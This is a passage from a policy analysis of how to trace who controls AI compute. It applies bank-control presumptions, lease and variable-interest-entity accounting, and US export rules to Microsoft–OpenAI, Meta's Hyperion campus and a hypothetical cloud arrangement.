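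The right to enter a site has no counterpart in the banking test because physical access gives little power over a bank, whose assets are mostly loans and other financial claims. AI chips are physical objects that someone with access can unplug or remove. A colocation landlord might have that access even with no shares in its customer and no say in its business.

A right to approve new customers closely resembles the restrictive contracts in the bank rule. Suppose D's contract let it veto any other customer at V's site. D would have some control over who else gets compute, and if it also owned 5% of C, the Board would have to consider whether the veto significantly restricted C as a whole. If C ran fifty other sites, the veto probably wouldn't. This is a weakness of the test for tracing compute, because a veto over a single very large site could be important even when the company that runs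 it has plenty of other business.

### Applying the rule to C and D

C owns 20% of D, which puts C in the highest band if its shares carry votes in proportion. The limit on business dealings in that band is 2% of D's annual revenue or expenses. D rents 90,000 chips from C, which costs D about $1.6 billion a year at an assumed price of $2 per chip-hour. D would need total expenses of more than $79 billion a year for the contract to fall below 2%, so under the Board's approach C would almost certainly be presumed to control D.

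If C cut its stake to 12%, the limit would rise to 5%, and D would need expenses above roughly $32 billion to escape the presumption. If C held 7%, D would need about $16 billion. If C held 4%, the contract wouldn't trigger the presumption, whatever D's budget. C couldn't reduce its stake under the rule by exchanging shares for options, because the rule generally treats the holder of an option as if it already had the shares.

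C could try to rebut the presumption by showing that D has other suppliers and a board that regularly rejects C's proposals. That would be harder if D's models ran only on C's systems. The five-year term might help D while it lasts, because a provider that has promised capacity for five years has less leverage than one that can leave on 90 days' notice, a difference the percentages also don't reflect.

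The rule also gives a clearer answer about C and V than the beneficial-ownership tests, which left the status of C's owner, Q, in doubt. C's stake in V is again in the highest band, and C's rent is far more than 2% of V's revenue, so the Board would presume that C controls V. The trace would then lead to Q, though the Act concerns control by companies and Q is a person.

F also controls V. C could cite this in its defence, because the Board has traditionally considered whether other large shareholders can resist an investor. I think that argument would be fairly strong for V's decisions about debt or dividends but weak for control of the machines, because F's votes don't affect them until the lease ends.

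If C sold its one-fifth stake in V to F, the presumption based on rent would disappear, even though C's staff would still run every machine at the site. There would then be no sign of control under the bank rule unless C also had a contract to manage V or accounting rules required C to consolidate it.

Under this test, C controls D, which controls no other company. D uses most of the site but owns no shares in C or V, so no amount of business with either would create a presumption that D controls it.

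### Microsoft and OpenAI

Microsoft has invested in OpenAI since 2019 and sells it cloud computing. Neither company is a bank, and no regulator has applied the 2020 rule to them, so what follows is only an analogy.

Microsoft had committed $13 billion to OpenAI and paid in $11.9 billion of it by June 30, 2026, according to a company filing cited by 陆 (2026) in *OpenAI撑起微软七成AI收入，合作背后竞争升温*. In the year to that date, Microsoft received $24.1 billion from its commercial agreements with OpenAI, including a share of OpenAI's revenue. OpenAI had also agreed in October 2025 to buy $250 billion of Microsoft's Azure cloud services. Bishop (2026), in *Bigger than Bing or Xbox*, reports that OpenAI's payments to Microsoft rose to $10 billion in the quarter to September 30, from an average of about $6 billion a quarter in the previous year.

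Microsoft held roughly 27% of OpenAI after the October 2025 restructuring. The stake has probably shrunk since, because OpenAI has taken on new investors. Amazon completed a $50 billion investment that gave it roughly 5%, according to Insider Monkey's *Amazon (AMZN) Paid $50 Billion for OpenAI*, which relays a July 2026 Financial Times report.

If Microsoft's shares count as voting shares, its exact percentage hardly matters. At 25% or more, it would control OpenAI outright. Between 5% and 25%, its business dealings with OpenAI would trigger a presumption of control. The loosest limit on those dealings is 10% of OpenAI's annual expenses, so Microsoft's $24.1 billion would fall below it only if those expenses exceeded $241 billion. On Bishop's figures, that is more than two and a half times Microsoft's revenue in its latest quarter, and OpenAI is a much smaller company.

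Whether Microsoft's shares count as voting shares is harder to settle. Under the bank rule, shares are nonvoting if they give the holder no say in choosing directors, are essentially a passive investment, and carry only the limited votes that the law usually gives such shares. Since the OpenAI Foundation chooses the directors, Microsoft could argue that its shares are nonvoting. It would then fall into the lowest band, where the rule sets no limit on business dealings. Its stake is also below a third of total equity, so the presumption of control based on total equity wouldn't apply either. The counterargument is that an investor with a $250 billion supply agreement is hardly passive.

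Microsoft's governance rights suggest that it doesn't control OpenAI. It appoints none of OpenAI's directors, and in 2024 it gave up a nonvoting observer's seat on the board, which the bank rule wouldn't have counted. Its contractual restrictions on OpenAI have also loosened. 陆 reports that the two companies revised their agreement in April 2026 to let OpenAI offer its models and products on other platforms. In July, *Microsoft Gives Up Exclusive Rights to OpenAI Models Amid Partnership Reset* (Malik, 2026) described Microsoft as giving up exclusive access to them. An exclusivity clause that kept OpenAI off rival clouds might well have counted as a right that significantly restricts a company's activities. Without one, the case for control rests mainly on shares and spending.

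On balance, the analogy supports calling Microsoft a very influential supplier and shareholder, but not confidently calling it OpenAI's controller, because whether it has control depends on how one classifies its shares. The foundation would satisfy the Act's test for directors without relying on any presumption.

The limit on business dealings applies only to holders of at least 5% of the votes. If Amazon held 5% of OpenAI's votes, business amounting to a tenth of OpenAI's expenses would trigger the limit, but at 4.9% Amazon could supply all of OpenAI's compute without triggering it. As with Microsoft, this assumes that the shares carry votes. Reports that put the stake at "roughly" 5% are too imprecise to show whether Amazon reaches the threshold.

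### Dependence in both directions

OpenAI's payments made up about 11% of Microsoft's revenue in the quarter to September 30, Bishop reports. 陆 estimates that OpenAI provided about 70% of Microsoft's AI revenue in the year to June, and adds that OpenAI owed Microsoft $6 billion at the end of that period. Microsoft would lose a lot of revenue if OpenAI left, so it seems odd to say that Microsoft controls OpenAI just because it is a supplier.

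Under the Federal Reserve's rule, Microsoft's dependence on OpenAI would be relevant to a different question, whether OpenAI controls Microsoft. The Federal Reserve would presume control if OpenAI's payments stayed at 11%, above the 10% limit, for a year and OpenAI also had 5% of Microsoft's votes. OpenAI isn't among Microsoft's large shareholders, so the Federal Reserve wouldn't presume that it controls Microsoft.

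I don't find this answer fully convincing for compute, because what each side loses by ending the relationship depends on the market. When chips are scarce, the provider can rent the freed capacity to someone else within weeks, while the developer has no other provider to turn to. In a glut, the developer can choose among providers, while the provider is left with idle machines and debts. A fixed percentage gives the same result in both cases. To measure the power to withhold compute, an analyst would do better to estimate how long each side would need to replace the other.

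### Influence over a company and command of its machines

Some commenters argued that the Federal Reserve was confusing influence over a business relationship with influence over a company's management. This objection is stronger when the test is applied to compute. Even if Microsoft had a controlling influence over OpenAI, Microsoft staff wouldn't necessarily choose which models OpenAI trained or be able to log in to OpenAI's systems.

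Treating influence as command would also worsen the double counting at Abilene. If an analyst treated Microsoft as OpenAI's controller and credited it with everything OpenAI uses, Microsoft's total would include the whole campus, even though it neither owns the chips nor sells the capacity there. The same campus would also be credited to the foundation, and might be credited to Amazon if its stake turned out to be 5%. The bank rule can allow several controllers of one company because its purpose is to decide who needs supervision, but a tally of market shares would count the same compute more than once.

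I would therefore use the bank rule to find connections between companies, and keep a separate record of the five rights over compute at each site. The entry for Abilene would then list Microsoft only as a large shareholder in the user. Naming one controller per site would be simpler, but it would be wrong for at least some purposes.

### Ordinary supply contracts

Many commenters thought the limits on business dealings were far too low. A bank that bought 15% of a small technology firm and then became its customer could easily provide 2% of its revenue without running the firm. At least one commenter proposed limits of 50%, 33% and 25% for the three bands, instead of 10%, 5% and 2%. The Federal Reserve kept its figures and refused to exempt arm's-length contracts, even where other suppliers were available.

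Higher limits would matter in these cases. At 25%, C's contract would trigger a presumption only if D's annual expenses were about $6.3 billion or less, and Microsoft's dealings with OpenAI would do so only if OpenAI's were about $96 billion or less. The result would then depend on the developer's accounts, which outsiders may not have.

Whether a low limit is reasonable depends on the consequences of crossing it. An investor found to control a bank faces permanent supervision and restrictions on its other business, so a mistaken finding is a serious burden. Some commenters contrasted this with the Change in Bank Control Act, a separate law under which an investor only has to file a one-time notice. For compute, a low limit would be easier to defend if crossing it meant disclosing the relationship than if it meant giving up chips or customers.

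People who complain that the rule covers ordinary contracts also overlook how much it leaves out. A supplier with less than 5% of the votes can provide all of a company's compute without triggering the limit. SpaceX's agreement with Anthropic over Colossus 1 wouldn't count on its own, even though SpaceX can end it. For anyone worried about the power to withhold compute, this gap is a bigger problem than the rule covering a few harmless contracts.

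## Looking through leases and special purpose vehicles

A tenant owns no shares in its landlord, so a test based on shares can't connect the two. In the invented example, share-based tests already miss AI developer D, which uses 90,000 of vehicle V's chips, and they would also miss cloud company C if it sold its one-fifth stake in V.

Accountants have dealt with a similar problem for decades. A company that leases its aircraft, or moves its factories into a separate company, can appear to have few assets and little debt. Accounting standards include two tests based on contracts. The lease test determines who controls the use of a particular asset, and the variable interest entity test determines who controls a company when share ownership doesn't reliably show this. Large companies already apply both tests, and their auditors can read contracts that few outsiders can see.

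### The lease test

US companies follow a standard called ASC 842, and companies in most other countries follow IFRS 16. Under both, a contract contains a lease if it meets three conditions:

- It depends on an identified asset, such as a particular building or particular machines.
- The customer has the right to substantially all the economic benefit from using the asset during the contract.
- The customer directs the asset's use, which mostly means deciding how and for what purpose it runs.

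If any condition fails, the customer is buying a service and the supplier keeps control of the asset.

The link from V to C easily passes the test. The lease covers a particular site and the chips in it, and V has no other machines to substitute. C gets all the benefit of using the chips, because income from renting out an asset counts as a benefit of using it. C also chooses the customers and runs the machines. It therefore controls the use of all 100,000 chips for 15 years, although V keeps title.

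### When the supplier can swap the machines

The link from C to D depends on details of their contract. A customer has no identified asset if the supplier has a "substantive" right to substitute another asset throughout the contract. The right is substantive only if the supplier can make the swap in practice and would gain from it. A right to replace broken machines doesn't count.

Two examples published with IFRS 16 illustrate the difference between leasing a server and buying a service. In the first, the contract is a lease. The customer rents a particular server for three years and decides which data to store on it, and the supplier replaces it only if it malfunctions. In the second, the contract is for a service, even though the servers are on the customer's premises. The supplier promises a network service of a certain quality and can reconfigure or replace its servers to provide it.

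D's contract could resemble either example. If it lists 90,000 chips in particular racks, and C may replace only faulty ones, D has a lease and controls how those chips are used for five years. If it promises only the equivalent of 90,000 chips, and C can profitably move D's work between data centers, D has bought a service and C keeps control of everything. C would need other data centers to move the work, because it has only 10,000 spare chips at V's site.

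D might instead have a right to 90% of the site's output, with no particular chips set aside and no other site where C could run the work. A share of capacity that isn't physically separate is an identified asset only if it amounts to substantially all of the whole, as when one customer takes nearly all the capacity of a fiber-optic cable. The standards give no percentage for this purpose. US accountants often use 90%, a figure from another part of ASC 842, and D's share would be exactly at that threshold.

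This is a serious weakness for tracing compute, because D could train the same model at the same price under any of these contracts. A supplier's right to substitute other chips may also have little practical effect, because large training runs need tens of thousands of chips on one fast network and few providers have a second set idle. A customer that can't readily tell whether its supplier's right is substantive must presume that it isn't, so doubtful cases tend to be classified as leases.

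The split between leases and services also appears in company accounts. Meta's *Form 10-Q* (2026), its report for the quarter to March 2026, lists $182.88 billion of leases that hadn't yet begun, for data centers, colocation and network infrastructure. It separately lists $237.67 billion of other binding commitments, mostly for cloud capacity from other companies, servers, data centers and consumer hardware. An analyst who counted only the leases would miss the cloud capacity, and neither figure shows how many chips are involved.

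The lease test is also better at finding who uses compute than who can withhold it. The contract may let C ban some uses of the chips or suspend D's access for not paying its bills. The standards treat such terms as protection for the supplier, so D would still count as directing the use of its 90,000 chips.

### The variable interest entity test

ASC 810, the US standard on consolidation, determines when one company must include another's assets and debts in its own accounts. Normally, the company that holds a majority of the other's votes must do so. But a special purpose vehicle may have too little money from its shareholders to operate without outside support, or its shareholders may have no important decisions to make. Under ASC 810, such a company is a variable interest entity.

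The "primary beneficiary" of a variable interest entity must consolidate it. This is the party that has power over the activities that most affect the entity's economic performance and also bears losses or receives benefits that could be significant to the entity. IFRS 10, the international standard, similarly requires both power and exposure to gains and losses.

Choosing the most important activities is often the hardest step. At a conference in December 2025, Ella Karafiat, an accountant at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US securities regulator, discussed which activities might matter most for a company that owns a single data center. The candidates included construction, leasing, operations and maintenance, and remarketing, which means finding new tenants or buyers. Deloitte's Heads Up newsletter reported the remarks in *Highlights of the 2025 AICPA & CIMA Conference*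 (2025).

A residual value guarantee can shift losses from V's owners and lenders to C. Suppose C guarantees that V's site will be worth $500 million when the lease ends, and it turns out to be worth $300 million. C then pays V the $200 million difference. This exposure can satisfy the second half of the test, but it doesn't give C power by itself.

If V borrowed most of its money, it is probably a variable interest entity, and C is probably its primary beneficiary. C bears losses through the guarantee and its 20% stake. C's upkeep of the site and choice of customers affect whether C can pay the rent and what the property is worth afterwards. The chips will be nearly worthless after 15 years, leaving little to sell or lease again except the building and its power connection. F could argue that it controls V's borrowing and any sale of the site, and an auditor might agree if those decisions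 mattered more than C's.

The test doesn't extend to D, which bears none of V's losses. C also wouldn't have to consolidate D if D is an ordinary company with enough capital of its own, because C has only a fifth of the votes. The bank rule led to the opposite result for C and D, even though it also presumes control wherever US accounting rules require consolidation.

| Link | Lease test | Variable interest entity test |
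|---|---|---|
| V to C | C controls the use of all 100,000 chips for 15 years | C probably controls V |
| C to D, with 90,000 particular chips | D controls their use for five years | Neither controls the other |
| C to D, with work C can move between sites | C keeps control of all the chips | Neither controls the other |

### Meta's Hyperion campus

In October 2025, Meta formed the joint venture that owns Hyperion. Meta contributed land and unfinished construction, and it announced that funds managed by Blue Owl put in about $7 billion in cash. Meta received about $3 billion from the venture. The two sides agreed to fund the roughly $27 billion of development costs in proportion to their 80% and 20% stakes.

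Most of the money came from bonds issued one level above the venture. The holding company Beignet Investor owns Blue Owl's 80% stake and sold $27.3 billion of bonds, according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted in Slashdot's *Meta Auditor EY Raised Red Flag on Data-Center Accounting*. The bonds mature in about 24 years, according to The Straits Times' *The growing financial risks from this AI boom* (2026). Empower's *Louisiana Data Centers* (2026) lists the investment managers PIMCO and BlackRock and a subsidiary of the insurer Prudential Financial among the main bondholders. S&P rated the bonds A+ because Meta backs the project, but they yielded 6.58% at issue, which Fortune describes as closer to the level of junk bonds.

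Meta's leases start in 2029 and run for four years, with a total initial commitment of about $12.31 billion. Meta can renew them for up to 20 years in all, but it could also leave in 2033, even though the bondholders have lent for decades. Bisnow reports that leases to the largest technology companies usually last at least ten years.

The residual value guarantee makes up for this. Meta reports a total threshold of about $28 billion, which falls over time. If Meta ends or doesn't renew a lease, and certain other conditions hold, it may have to pay the amount by which the property's value falls short of its threshold. If a building had a threshold of $3 billion and were worth $2 billion, Meta would owe at most $1 billion. The guarantee helped start a bidding war among lenders, according to Bloomberg Law's *Meta's Backstop Is Linchpin for $26 Billion AI Data-Center Deal* (2025).

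Meta doesn't consolidate the venture. It accepts that the venture is a variable interest entity but says that remarketing the campus, including negotiating with future tenants and selling individual properties, most affects the venture's economic performance. Meta concludes that it isn't the primary beneficiary because it doesn't control those decisions. It does manage construction and the property. Meta puts its maximum loss at $45.99 billion, mostly from the guarantee and the leases. The rest is its $2.37 billion stake and, by subtraction, roughly $3.3 billion that it still has to contribute.

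### Whether Meta's accounting is right

In a column quoted in *Meta's Accounting of Its Louisiana Data Centre 'Strains Credibility'*, Jonathan Weil of the Wall Street Journal wrote that the result "looks too good to be true, and it probably is". Meta's auditor, EY, approved the treatment but listed it as a critical audit matter, a label for especially difficult judgments. IFR's *Hyperion irony* (2026), an opinion piece in a trade magazine, questions how something can be "off-balance sheet while being so clearly on risk", given Meta's exposure, and calls the decision a close call that another auditor might make differently.

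Bearing the risk is only half of the test, so Meta can have huge exposure and still be right not to consolidate. In *Beyond the hype*, deepquarry and McKenna add that an auditor's label shows a judgment was hard to audit, not that the accounting was aggressive. They take no position on whether Meta should consolidate.

The case against Meta rests on how it identified the most important activities. Remarketing may not matter until 2033, or until 2049 if Meta uses all its renewals, while Meta manages construction and upkeep from the start. Under ASC 810, an economic interest far larger than a company's formal power can also be a sign that the company has more power. Meta's fifth of the equity and possible $46 billion loss on a $27 billion campus seem to fit that description. In Meta's favor, the campus should outlast the first leases by many years, and a property manager may decide very little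 when the owners approve its budget. It is hard to call Meta's conclusion wrong without seeing the venture agreement.

Some of the criticism concerns secrecy instead. In a letter to the Treasury secretary, senators cited Hyperion as an example of deals that help companies obscure their balance sheets (Senate Banking Committee, 2026). The AI Now Institute's *Require Full-Deal Transparency* recommends that federal policymakers ban vehicles that hide data center investments, or fully investigate the deals. Sheri York, an SEC accountant, asked only for clear disclosure, according to Bloomberg Law's *SEC Calls for Clear Disclosure About AI Data Center Financing* (2026).

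By July 2026, Meta had raised its planned investment in the five-gigawatt campus to $50 billion, according to *Meta reaches $50 billion investment in 5-gigawatt Louisiana data center* (Baeza Garcia, 2026). The 80/20 split still applied to the $27 billion facility in October, but it wouldn't automatically cover the extra investment. Meta also announced a joint venture with BlackRock to develop and own a campus in El Paso, Texas (Verdict, 2026), so Hyperion is unlikely to remain the only case.

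### Who controls Hyperion under each test

| Test | Result for the original campus |
|---|---|
| Legal title | The joint venture |
| Majority ownership | Funds managed by Blue Owl |
| EU beneficial-ownership rules | Probably the decision-makers at Blue Owl |
| Bank rule, by analogy | The funds, and also Meta once it pays rent |
| Lease test | Meta, from 2029 |
| Variable interest entity test | On Meta's reading, not Meta, which points to Blue Owl's side. On its critics' reading, Meta |

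Mark Zuckerberg is in the same position as Q, who controls C in the invented example. He would be a beneficial owner of the venture only if Meta controlled it by other means.

These results apply to the campus but not necessarily to the chips in it. The venture's announced budget doesn't include chips, so Meta will presumably install and own them. If so, the argument over consolidation hardly matters for who controls the compute. If Meta left, Blue Owl's side could choose the next tenant, but Meta could take its chips.

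### Chips and buildings with different owners

When chips and buildings have different owners, an analyst has to apply the accounting tests to each separately. Karafiat noted that one deal may contain separate leases for the building, the servers and the power equipment. At Hyperion, a trace from the building leads to the Blue Owl funds, while a trace from the chips leads to Meta.

For compute, it makes sense to start with the chips, because they perform the computation and their owner can move them. But the record should also include the landlord. A company can't run 100,000 chips in an ordinary warehouse, and finding another building with enough electricity could take years. A landlord that can end the lease therefore has some power to withhold compute, even if it doesn't operate any servers.

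Another campus in Louisiana involves more parties. The developer Hut 8 signed a 15-year, $7 billion lease in December 2025 for a site that will serve Anthropic. Empower describes the cloud company Fluidstack as a party to the lease and Google as a backer of the deal, with debt expected to provide 85% of the financing. The lease covers 245 megawatts but doesn't establish who will own the chips. An analyst could attribute the building to Hut 8, but would need Fluidstack's and Anthropic's contracts to attribute the chips.

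### Short terms with options to renew

A tenant has more control under a four-year lease it can extend to 20 years than under a five-year contract it can't extend. Under the lease standards, the term includes renewals that the customer is "reasonably certain" to use. Meta's initial commitment is about $3.1 billion a year, so 20 years at the same rent would total roughly $62 billion. Meta's accounts therefore depend heavily on whether it expects to renew, although its right to stay is the same either way.

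SpaceX's prospectus described a 90-day notice period for ending Anthropic's use of Colossus 1. If neither side would have faced a significant penalty for leaving, the lease term for accounting purposes would have been about 90 days. Companies may leave leases of 12 months or less off their balance sheets, so under those terms Anthropic could have used the whole site without recording a lease asset.

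For compute, two dates are more useful than a single contract length. The first is the earliest date on which the provider can take the chips back, and the second is the latest date until which the user can insist on keeping them. At Hyperion, the second date is 2049 for the buildings. Under the first version of the Colossus 1 deal, both dates were never more than about three months away.

### Rights that arise only after a default

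Lenders often have the right to seize AI chips if the borrower defaults. Accounting standards generally treat this kind of right as protective, meaning it doesn't give the lender control before a default. This seems right for compute as well. A bank with a claim on 50,000 chips can't choose what they run, and counting them as the bank's would make banks appear to control as much compute as some of the largest AI companies.

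The position can change quickly, though. CoreWeave, a cloud company that rents out AI chips, has secured each of its delayed-draw loans on contracts with particular customers, according to *CoreWeave* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026). Lenders are paid first from the cash each deal brings in. One of the loans, for $8.5 billion, reportedly depends on contracts with Meta. If such a deal failed, the lenders might gain some say over chips that Meta had expected to use, while CoreWeave's other deals continued.

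Under some contracts, the amount of compute a customer gets depends on how much other customers buy. Meta has promised to buy up to $14.72 billion of cloud capacity over five years, less whatever the provider sells to others, so nobody can say in advance how much of this compute Meta will use. Attributing all of it to Meta would double-count any chips that other customers rent, while attributing none would ignore Meta's obligation to buy the rest.

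In its accounting for Hyperion, Meta gives great weight to a different kind of future event, its own departure. Blue Owl's side will have to find new tenants only if Meta leaves, but Meta treats the power to do so as decisive today because it considers the venture's economic performance over its whole life. A regulator worried about the next large training run would care much more about who can use the site this year. The regulator could list contingent rights separately, with the event that triggers each one, and move a lender into the main record only after a default.

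### Three ways to attribute the same chips

An analyst can attribute V's 100,000 chips in at least three ways:

| Method | Result for V's site | Main problem |
|---|---|---|
| All to one party | C has 100,000 | D's use disappears |
| Split by share of capacity | D has 90,000 and C has 10,000 | C's power to cut off D disappears |
| Several parties, by type of right | V has title to 100,000. C operates 100,000, uses 10,000 and can cut off the other 90,000. D uses 90,000 | There is no single total for each party |

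Attributing all the chips to one party is simple and works well if every analyst uses the same rule. Epoch AI does roughly this when it assigns rented chips to the cloud company. When analysts combine lists that follow different rules, they can count the same chips twice. If one list gives C 100,000 chips because it operates them, and another gives D 90,000 of the same chips because it uses them, the combined total is 190,000 instead of 100,000.

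Splitting by capacity avoids that error, because the shares add up to the number of chips. It also shows much more clearly who is using compute. Suppose D also owns and runs a second site with 100,000 chips. Attributing each site to its operator gives C and D half the compute each, while splitting by capacity gives D 190,000 of the 200,000 chips, or 95%. The 95% figure would be far more worrying to anyone concerned about one developer getting ahead, but it wouldn't show that C could take away nearly half of D's compute.

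The split also needs a rule about unused capacity. If D reserves 90,000 chips but runs only 60,000, C might sell the idle time to someone else. An analyst who counts D's full reservation and the other customer's actual use will count 30,000 chips twice. Counting only actual use for everyone fixes the total, but leaves out D's right to take the idle chips back. Customers who resell capacity create the same problem one step further down the leasing chain.

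Recording several parties by type of right lets the analyst add up the chips each party uses, or the chips each could withhold. Each total is meaningful as long as the two are never added together. At Abilene, Oracle would appear under title and OpenAI under use, and the campus would still count only once in the world total. However, the analyst can't use this record to produce a single ranking of who controls the most compute, which many readers want.

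A sensible compromise is to publish shares by use, because they sum to the total, and to keep the fuller record as a supplement. For V's site, the main table would show D with 90,000 chips and C with 10,000. The record would add V's title, C's right to cut D off, the date each contract ends, and any lender's claim after a default. Most of these entries come from unpublished contracts, so an outside analyst would have to leave many blank or mark them as estimates.

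## US export rules that trace compute to an ultimate parent

Most of the contracts that would complete such a record are private, but chip sellers and data center operators can read their own. US export rules make these companies do the tracing. A seller breaks the law if it ships AI chips without a license to a corporate group that requires one, so it has to find out which group its customer belongs to. Since November 2026 it has often had to find out the same about its customer's customers.

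The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department's export control office, issues the rules. They trace a company to its ultimate parent and check where that parent is headquartered.

### From the destination to the buyer's parent

When BIS first restricted AI chips in October 2022, whether a seller needed a license depended mainly on where the chips were going. A seller needed one to ship them to China but not to Singapore, so a Chinese company could have a Singapore subsidiary buy the chips and run them there.

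The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) closed this route. From November 17, 2023, a seller needed a license to supply chips to any company "headquartered in, or whose ultimate parent company is headquartered in" Macau or a country in Country Group D:5, wherever the chips were going. Country Group D:5 lists the countries under a US arms embargo, including China, Russia and Iran. The rest of this section calls these companies covered companies.

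A company is covered if either it or its ultimate parent has its head office in a country the rule targets. A Beijing company's Singapore subsidiary is therefore covered because of its parent, and a company with its head office in Beijing is covered even if Americans own it. The place of incorporation makes no difference. Alibaba's top company is incorporated in the Cayman Islands but runs its business from Hangzhou, so it is covered.

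### Whether the test had lapsed

In January 2025 the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which required a license to send advanced chips almost anywhere in the world. The rule also moved the older headquarters test for the most powerful chips into the same section of the regulations as the new worldwide license requirement. In May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it wouldn't enforce the rule's new requirements, which gave exporters reason to wonder whether BIS was still enforcing the headquarters test. *BIS confirms advanced chip license requirements* (2026) describes this as industry confusion.

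A year later, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) stated in its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (May 31, 2026) that the headquarters test still applied. BIS reasoned that the test predated the AI Diffusion Rule, so a promise not to enforce that rule's additions did not affect it.

This is a fair reading of the 2025 announcement, but exporters had to work it out on their own for a year. BIS seems to have recognized the difficulty. The guidance let genuine data center operators keep using and servicing the chips they had "until further notice".

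### The Affiliates Rule

BIS also lists particular foreign companies that need a license to receive American goods. Until 2025, a subsidiary that wasn't on the list could generally buy what its listed parent couldn't. The Affiliates Rule of September 2025 extended the restrictions to any foreign company in which listed parties own 50% or more, directly or indirectly. BIS adds listed owners' stakes together, as OFAC does for sanctions.

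The rule also treated unknown ownership stakes as a "red flag". If an exporter knew that a listed party owned part of a customer but couldn't find out how much, it had to resolve the question or get a license. Under the European Union's beneficial-ownership rules, a company that can't identify an owner explains why and names its managers instead. The American approach gives customers a strong reason to disclose their owners, since they may not get their chips otherwise, but it also penalizes honest companies with complicated shareholdings.

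After a trade truce between the United States and China, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *One Year Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls* (2025) suspended the rule, which had been in force for about six weeks. BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls* (2026) extended the suspension to January 10, 2027, without giving a reason. Six weeks is too short to show whether exporters can reliably trace whether ownership reaches the 50% threshold.

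### Renting instead of buying

A Shanghai company's Malaysian subsidiary needed a license to buy 1,000 H100s, but the Shanghai company could rent the same chips without one from a Malaysian company with no Chinese parent. BIS had advised in 2009 and again in 2014 that export rules didn't cover the supply of cloud computing, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

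BIS began to look at remote users in January 2026. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) required companies applying for certain licenses to list remote users whose ultimate parent is headquartered in specified countries. Data centers that needed no license did not have to list these users.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) rule *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) goes much further. It took effect on November 19 as an interim final rule, which means it applies while BIS collects comments. The comment period ends on January 19, 2027. Because of an executive order, the rule uses the term "Super Intelligence" where earlier rules used "artificial intelligence".

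AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026) describes the rule as treating remote access as an export. But BIS still licenses the movement of the chips, and now also asks whom the data center will serve. Wiley notes that the rule narrows BIS's earlier position on cloud computing but does not entirely overturn it.

### Section 744.24 step by step

The new section 744.24 requires a license when all of these conditions hold:

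- Someone exports AI chips, reexports them from one foreign country to another, or transfers them within a foreign country.
- The chips are for a data center that will provide computing power to or for a covered company, directly or indirectly.
- The computing power provided exceeds 12,000,000 in total processing performance (TPP), the measure of computing power in US export rules.
- The party moving the chips has "knowledge" of this.

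Knowledge in export law includes awareness that something is highly probable, and officials can infer that awareness from deliberate avoidance of the facts. A seller therefore can't protect itself by declining to ask why a small Malaysian company wants 10,000 chips. But a seller that asks reasonable questions and receives convincing lies may not have knowledge, because the standard isn't strict liability.

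The words "to or for" apply to more than covered companies with their own accounts. If a contractor in Singapore rents 2,000 chips to train a model for a Beijing laboratory, the contractor is the customer, but the computing power is for the laboratory. "Indirect" access should similarly cover capacity that passes through a reseller. It is less clear whether the wording covers a Chinese company that buys answers from somebody else's model. The chips do work for that company, but it controls neither the model nor the machines.

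Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the threshold can apply to one data center or to several "linked" ones, meaning data centers that share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. An operator therefore can't avoid the rule by splitting a customer's work among linked data centers. The law firm advises operators to consider whether to separate the compute that serves covered companies from the rest.

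Building the chips into a foreign product doesn't avoid the restriction either. Export rules usually ignore a small share of American content in foreign-made goods, but this exemption doesn't apply where a party knows of the prohibited use. BIS reviews license applications case by case, so business that crosses the threshold may still be allowed.

A license is required only for an export, a reexport or a transfer abroad, even though the preamble refers to data centers "wherever located". A data center in Texas that buys its chips in the United States and rents them to a Chinese company does none of these things, so the rule probably doesn't cover it.

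### How many chips make 12,000,000 TPP

A chip's TPP is its peak speed multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. The formula is:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the number of multiply-and-add steps the chip can do each second, in trillions. The formula includes a factor of 2 because each step is two operations. Nvidia's published speeds already include both, so an analyst can multiply them by the bit length without doubling them. Where Nvidia gives a higher speed for "sparse" calculations, which skip zeros, the rules use the "dense" speed. If different bit lengths give different results, the rules use the highest.

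An H100 does about 989.5 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is 989.5 × 16 = 15,832. Dividing 12,000,000 by 15,832 gives 757.96, which means that 758 H100s exceed the threshold. The same calculation gives lower numbers for newer chips:

| Chip | Dense speed, trillions of operations a second | TPP | Chips needed to exceed 12,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 989.5 at 16 bits | 15,832 | 758 |
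| B200 | 2,250 at 16 bits | 36,000 | 334 |
| Chip in a GB200 rack | 2,500 at 16 bits | 40,000 | 301 |
| Chip in a GB300 rack | 15,000 at 4 bits | 60,000 | 201 |

A GB300 rack holds 72 chips, so three racks are enough to reach the threshold. At the speeds Nvidia has announced for Rubin, its next generation, a single rack could approach or exceed the threshold, depending on which of the announced figures counts. Unless BIS raises the threshold, smaller and smaller orders will reach it.

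The threshold is already low compared with the largest sites. Abilene's capacity is more than 1,300 times the threshold. Renting 758 H100s for a year would cost about $13 million at the $2 per chip-hour assumed earlier.

The Chinese developer DeepSeek reported that training its V3 model in 2024 took about 2.79 million chip-hours on H800s, which calculate as fast as H100s but have slower connections between chips. The same run would take about five months on 757 H800s, just below the threshold at which a provider needs a license. A company could train a model of that class without its provider needing a license, but much more slowly than a rival with 50,000 chips.

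The threshold also applies to each data center, not to the covered company's total compute. A Chinese developer could rent 700 H100s from each of ten unconnected providers and have 7,000 without any provider exceeding the threshold, and no party would have to add up the developer's compute. Scattered chips are poorly suited to a single training run, which needs a fast network, but they work well for answering users' requests.

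The result could also depend on whether BIS adds customers together and whether it counts the chips a customer reserves or only those it uses. The preamble refers to computing power for "an entity", while Morrison Foerster's summary refers to "companies". If BIS adds customers together, two unrelated Chinese firms with 400 H100s each would take a data center over the threshold. Reserved capacity raises the same difficulty as in a split of V's chips. A customer that reserves 900 H100s has access to about 14.2 million TPP, but if it runs only 600, it uses about 9.5 million. The word "access" supports counting the full reservation.

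### Changes of use and the 90-day provision

Under the November rule, a data center needs a license when it starts providing compute above the threshold to covered companies, even if its chips arrived long before. The requirement also applies if whoever holds the chips had no part in the original sale.

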